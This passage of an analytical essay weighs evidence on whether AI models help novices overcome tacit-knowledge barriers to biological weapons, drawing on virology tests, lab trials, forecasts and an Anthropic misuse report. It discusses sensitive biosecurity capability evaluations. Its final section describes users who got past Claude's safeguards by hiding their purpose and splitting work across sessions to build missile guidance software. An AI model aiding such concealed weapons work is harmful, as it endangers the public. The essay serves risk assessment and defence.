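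Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants assessments that take this into account. She asks which stage a technology speeds up, whether the effect extends beyond that stage, and what new complications it brings. She told Hear This Idea that she could not say AI would never help to produce a biological weapon. She objected that people assume each new technology will help completely, when they should estimate how much it will help.

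It is also unclear how far the histories of state programmes apply to a small group. A group with a lower goal might need less than the five years spent at Stepnogorsk, but it would also lack the plant's trained staff and visiting designers. In the Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that people with no background in biology might never succeed, while civilian biologists or former weapons scientists would have less to learn.

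Her evidence is therefore most relevant to inexperienced groups that want a weapon capable of mass casualties. But Moulange said that AI could now help people avoid some of the mistakes terrorists are known to have made. That is plausible for errors of fact, which probably contributed to Aum Shinrikyo's failure. AI seems less likely to help with problems caused by secrecy or by a leader who promotes loyalists.

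### Counting the cost of learning

Von Hippel defined stickiness as the extra cost of getting information to a given seeker in a usable form. That definition offers a way to compare these positions, but applying it to this dispute is an inference. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's article on AI cites neither von Hippel nor Szulanski. Her idea of knowledge reservoirs comes especially from another management scholar, Linda Argote, and her colleagues, as Eden and colleagues noted, while Brent and McKelvey trace tacit knowledge to Friedrich Hayek and Michael Polanyi.

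An amateur potter might need 100 hours to learn a difficult glaze: 30 reading, 20 consulting experts, 30 practising and 20 adapting the method to their kiln. If AI cuts the reading and consulting by 80 percent, those 50 hours become 10 and the total falls to 60. If the AI also gives bad advice that leads to 15 hours of failed firings, the total rises to 75. Even if AI removed all the reading and consulting and made no mistakes, the potter would still need 50 hours to practise and adapt the method.

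Whether saving 40 hours changes the outcome also depends on how long the potter is willing to keep trying. Someone willing to spend 70 hours would succeed with good advice but give up with bad advice or without AI.

The minimum of 50 hours also holds only if AI helps with nothing but reading and consulting. A model given photographs of spoiled pots might shorten the practice as well. If it cut practice and adaptation by a quarter and still saved 80 percent of the time on the rest, the total would be 47.5 hours.

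The dispute is mostly about how much of the effort each part of the learning takes. Brent and McKelvey's argument implies that words can save a large share of the effort. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that practice and adaptation take up most of it, and that some of it falls on a team and isn't counted in one person's hours. Jia and colleagues think that a harmful outcome takes fairly little practice. The hours in the example are invented, so they can't show who is right, but an experiment that recorded how novices spent their time could.

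### Putting experts' unstated rules into words

AI might also make knowledge less sticky at its source, by working out rules that experts follow but don't state. Cho, Funk and colleagues tested this in mathematics tutoring (*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, 2026). They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 320 conversations in which a young pupil had made a mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They asked the model to extract the experts' thinking as a set of steps.

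The researchers then asked people with no experience of tutoring mathematics to write replies to other pupils' mistakes, and analysed the work of 456 of them. Some participants received guidance that GPT-4o had drawn from the conversations, others received a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors, and a third group received none. On a ten-point scale, novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts. Those with the interview-based guide scored 0.43 below, and those with GPT-4o's guidance scored roughly level with the experts.

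GPT-4o's guidance had an advantage over the interview guide because it led to more caring replies, though not significantly more useful ones. It told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement, whereas the interview guide listed encouragement as one option among many. GPT-4o also scored the replies, so the results may have favoured the style of tutoring it recommended, although Cho and colleagues compared its scores with ratings by experienced tutors.

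The result supports Polanyi's claim that experts know more than they can tell, and it shows that a model can sometimes fill in part of what they leave out. But the model needed transcripts of the experts at work. When GPT-4o wrote its guidance without the conversations, novices did no better with it than with the interview guide. These tutors worked entirely in writing, so the transcripts captured everything they did. A transcript of laboratory work would miss the hand movements, and secret weapons programmes are unlikely to publish any records.

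Machines may be able to perform some of the skills that transcripts don't capture. Olvera writes that drug companies and well-funded laboratories already have automated systems that encode experts' small judgements, but that experts must recalibrate these systems for each new task. Even the most sceptical specialists she interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer.

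### What each side would do

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants policy to disrupt how programmes acquire expertise and integrate their work. She favours stronger export controls, even though she considers materials a smaller barrier than knowledge. She argues that a covert programme that has to buy from many suppliers ends up with equipment that fits together badly, and its staff must then do extra research that exposes the gaps in their knowledge. She would also add on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. Past programmes have stopped work or moved equipment merely because they feared discovery, and such interruptions are especially damaging when the material is alive.

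Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks that test whether models can guide users through the elements of success, and would use the results to make future models safer before release. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, they also support limits on who can use the most powerful models and who can obtain sensitive capabilities. They doubt that benchmarks alone will be enough. In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, they added that it might already be too late for better benchmarks to make a difference.

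SecureBio's essay warns against relying on laboratory inexperience as a security strategy, which implies that other safeguards should work even against people with basic skills. Olvera, who gives tacit knowledge more weight, wants evaluations to measure performance on real laboratory tasks. Otherwise, she argues, they will not detect it if AI begins to acquire the skills that novices need but now lack.

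The sharpest disagreement is over whether to regulate AI before such evidence exists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley opposes regulation as a first response because it could hold back useful medicine, and because she thinks fear of terrorism after 2001 produced costly and ineffective biosecurity projects. She wants bodies such as the US National Academies to first study what working scientists can and cannot do with AI. Such a study would produce better evidence than worst-case speculation, but the models might improve before it was finished.

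## What tests, laboratory trials and recorded misuse show

Researchers have used written questions to test AI models' practical laboratory knowledge, and have run trials in which beginners do the physical work. In September 2026, an AI company provided a third kind of evidence, an account of people who used its models for weapons projects.

### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology labs. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

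Virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the leading model when SecureBio published its results in 2025, scored 43.8 percent on the whole test and beat 94 percent of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, scored 57.4 percent, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of a safety report by Anthropic, the model's developer.

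The experts' score looks low partly because an answer counts as correct only if it picks out every true statement from a list of four to ten. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues, as virologists normally do when they are stuck. SecureBio thinks models do well because they have absorbed the equivalent of many such conversations from papers, online forums and patents. If so, much of this know-how was already written down, but scattered across many sources. The test can't measure much know-how that is truly unwritten, because somebody had to put each answer into words.

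OpenAI (2025), in the safety report for its gpt-oss models, describes an unpublished multiple-choice test that it wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to try to get closer to what experts learn only from each other. Some questions would require a person to know people in the field or track down a paper's authors, much as Collins's laser builders had to. Others should be answerable only by someone who has tried the procedure. Every model that OpenAI compared scored above 63 percent, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above the 80 percent that experts reached by consensus.

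The models did worse on a second set, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used, changing several steps of any that came from a publication, and then described realistic mistakes and the failures that followed. The models had to write a short diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. All of them, including o3, scored below 36.4 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The comparison with the virology test is loose, because the two used different experts and formats, but it suggests that in 2025 models were weaker on private variations of a procedure, which matter most to anyone adapting a method to a new laboratory.

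#### People using models

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could get this knowledge from a model. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions from several biology tests, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, with technical backgrounds, did longer computing tasks either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

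AI raised the novices' adjusted accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet alone and 27.7 percent with AI, slightly above the experts' score. This is a large effect, but the question-and-answer results come from only ten people.

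Models working alone often did better than novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3 percent. Novices didn't get the full benefit of the model's knowledge, which fits von Hippel's definition of stickiness when the person seeking information lacks background. They also judged their own answers poorly. When novices with AI said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 percent of the time, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that beginners can't tell good advice from bad. But novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so doubting the models didn't help them much either.

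AI gave novices no measurable advantage in one long virology task, where those with AI scored 53 percent and those without it scored 58 percent. Both groups received the key research paper, so AI could not help by finding it. This result is less reliable than the others because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

Newer models have not made written plans reliable. *Section 2* also reports a trial in which people used Anthropic's models to write a virology protocol. The protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and no one produced a complete protocol. People using Opus 4.6 did worse than those using Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.6 is newer, so differences of this size may partly be chance. In its assessment of a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that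 a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Whether it could help a beginner is a separate question.

### Novices in the laboratory

In an early test at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no experience of the work tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Some used an AI model, and the others had only the internet. There were signs that AI helped, but ten people are too few to rule out chance.

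*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger trial by the non-profit Active Site. Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

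The trial was meant to resemble learning without a teacher. Staff gave participants safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work. Participants received a goal for each task and had to find a method and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. Together they represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

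Only four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three tasks. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759). In cell culture, 68.8 percent of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without AI, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was slightly wider and statistically significant.

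Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, which suggests that AI helped people start and keep going even where it did not help them finish.

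#### What the low completion rates leave undecided

Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had chosen the number of participants by assuming success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models turned most beginners into competent virologists, but it can't show whether they gave moderate help or none.

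The setting also differed from a real attempt in ways that could bias the result either way. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire anything or join the tasks into one project, so even the nine who finished had not shown that they could carry out a whole project independently. But participants could work only during sessions, could not ask another person for help, and had just 156 hours.

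The AI group may not have used the models well, either. Forty percent of them never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so it isn't clear that using the models better would have helped. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

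#### Learning hand skills without a teacher

Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. The researchers had therefore expected it to be hard, but more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Video can show how somebody holds an instrument or what healthy cells look like, and a viewer can copy it and try again. The groups' preference for YouTube is hard to reconcile with the view that somatic tacit knowledge passes only from person to person, at least for basic techniques. It fits SecureBio's estimate that such skills take weeks to learn without supervision. The skills still take some effort to learn. On the second day, the organisers loosened the standard for moving on from the opening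 test, which involved measuring small volumes of liquid, because so many people had failed it.

### Why people failed at cloning

The result did not show whether participants had failed because they lacked manual skill or because the models gave them inadequate help. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, examined the AI group's transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out. They focused on cloning because its first step needs no manual skill. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them.

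The original analysis counted people as having requested the right materials even if they had also requested wrong pieces of DNA, as many had. By that count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials requested the right ones, which made this step look easy. Only 12 of those 56, or 21 percent, later succeeded, which seemed to point to a lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues instead checked which pieces each person had used in their last attempt.

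| Progress in the cloning task | People with AI |
|---|---|
| Took part in the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used a correct combination in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

By this count, 31 of the 60 people were following a plan that could not have worked at any level of laboratory skill. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. Because the models often gave incorrect advice, some failures that people had blamed on a lack of laboratory skill came from wrong information.

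If the other 31 people had received a correct plan, fewer than 41 percent of them might have succeeded at the hands-on step, because those who chose correctly may have been more able or more careful. Hands-on work was still a serious obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The reanalysis covers only the AI group, so it doesn't show whether AI made people more or less likely to choose correctly than a web search would have.

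It matters mainly for newer models, which no longer make several of these mistakes. Better advice can correct a bad plan, though it can't do much about poor manual skill. The 2025 models also performed much worse when novices worded their questions badly. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore think future trials could find more uplift, but that remains a prediction until novices repeat the laboratory work with newer models.

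### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most forecasters were too optimistic about both the novices and AI.

| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, with AI |
|---|---|---|
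| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how much a beginner has to learn, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's Soviet interviewee seemed to have done. However, there were only 17 virologists, and their difference from the other forecasters was not statistically significant.

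The result changed some forecasts, but not by much. Parry and colleagues had also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, forecasters put the risk at 0.7 percent. They evidently saw novices' laboratory skill as one of several influences on the risk.

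The median forecast was that 7 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11 percent in 2030. These forecasts were made before the reanalysis, which gives some reason to think they are too low.

Such trials are slow compared with the pace of new model releases. A researcher on the trial, writing for the evaluation organisation METR, noted that companies launched four leading models while it was running, and proposed running a new trial about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, which the researcher considered comparable to the cost of building a good written test, but there was a shortage of people able to run such trials.

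### Recorded misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes people who used Claude on real weapons projects. In the most advanced case, a group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of other missiles. The group used Claude in place of human software engineers to write and test the software that guides and steadies a missile in flight. It ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code.

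Anthropic blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed it. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that it could run without Claude.

The group test-fired one guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the users asked Claude to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever had a weapon ready for use. The software, the hardware or the launch itself could have caused the failure, so the test is weak evidence of how good the AI's help was.

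Anthropic did not say who the users were. The Houthi movement controls northern Yemen, and one of its officials called it "unreasonable and illogical" that the movement would rely on open sources to develop weapons, according to the Associated Press report *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI* (El Deeb, 2026).

Anthropic described three other cases of weapons development, none of which got as far as a field test.

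| Location | Use of Claude | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Yemen | Guidance software for a rocket and missiles | One rocket test-fired, apparently a failure |
| Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Simulation, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| China | Specification and proposal for an anti-torpedo system | Documents and parts of the software |
| China | Software for jamming radar and choosing air-defence targets | Twelve versions of the software |

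In all four cases, according to Anthropic, the users already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. Claude supplied software or documents that they could use directly. This avoids much of the difficulty of transferring knowledge, because a team can run a program without learning how to write it. The same report says that lone individuals carried out hacking campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but hacking takes place entirely on computers, while a rocket also has to work when launched.

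The report's five biological cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. They used Claude for tasks such as planning experiments, analysing data and writing grant applications, on research that could lead to medical treatments or to more dangerous organisms. In one case Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, which saves an expert time but isn't evidence that a beginner could do the research.

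These cases therefore reveal little about novices. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, not typical ones, and it could see only the part of the Yemeni programme that passed through Claude. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved the company's strongest models. A beginner who followed bad advice and gave up would probably not appear in such a report, nor would anyone who used a model running on their own computer.
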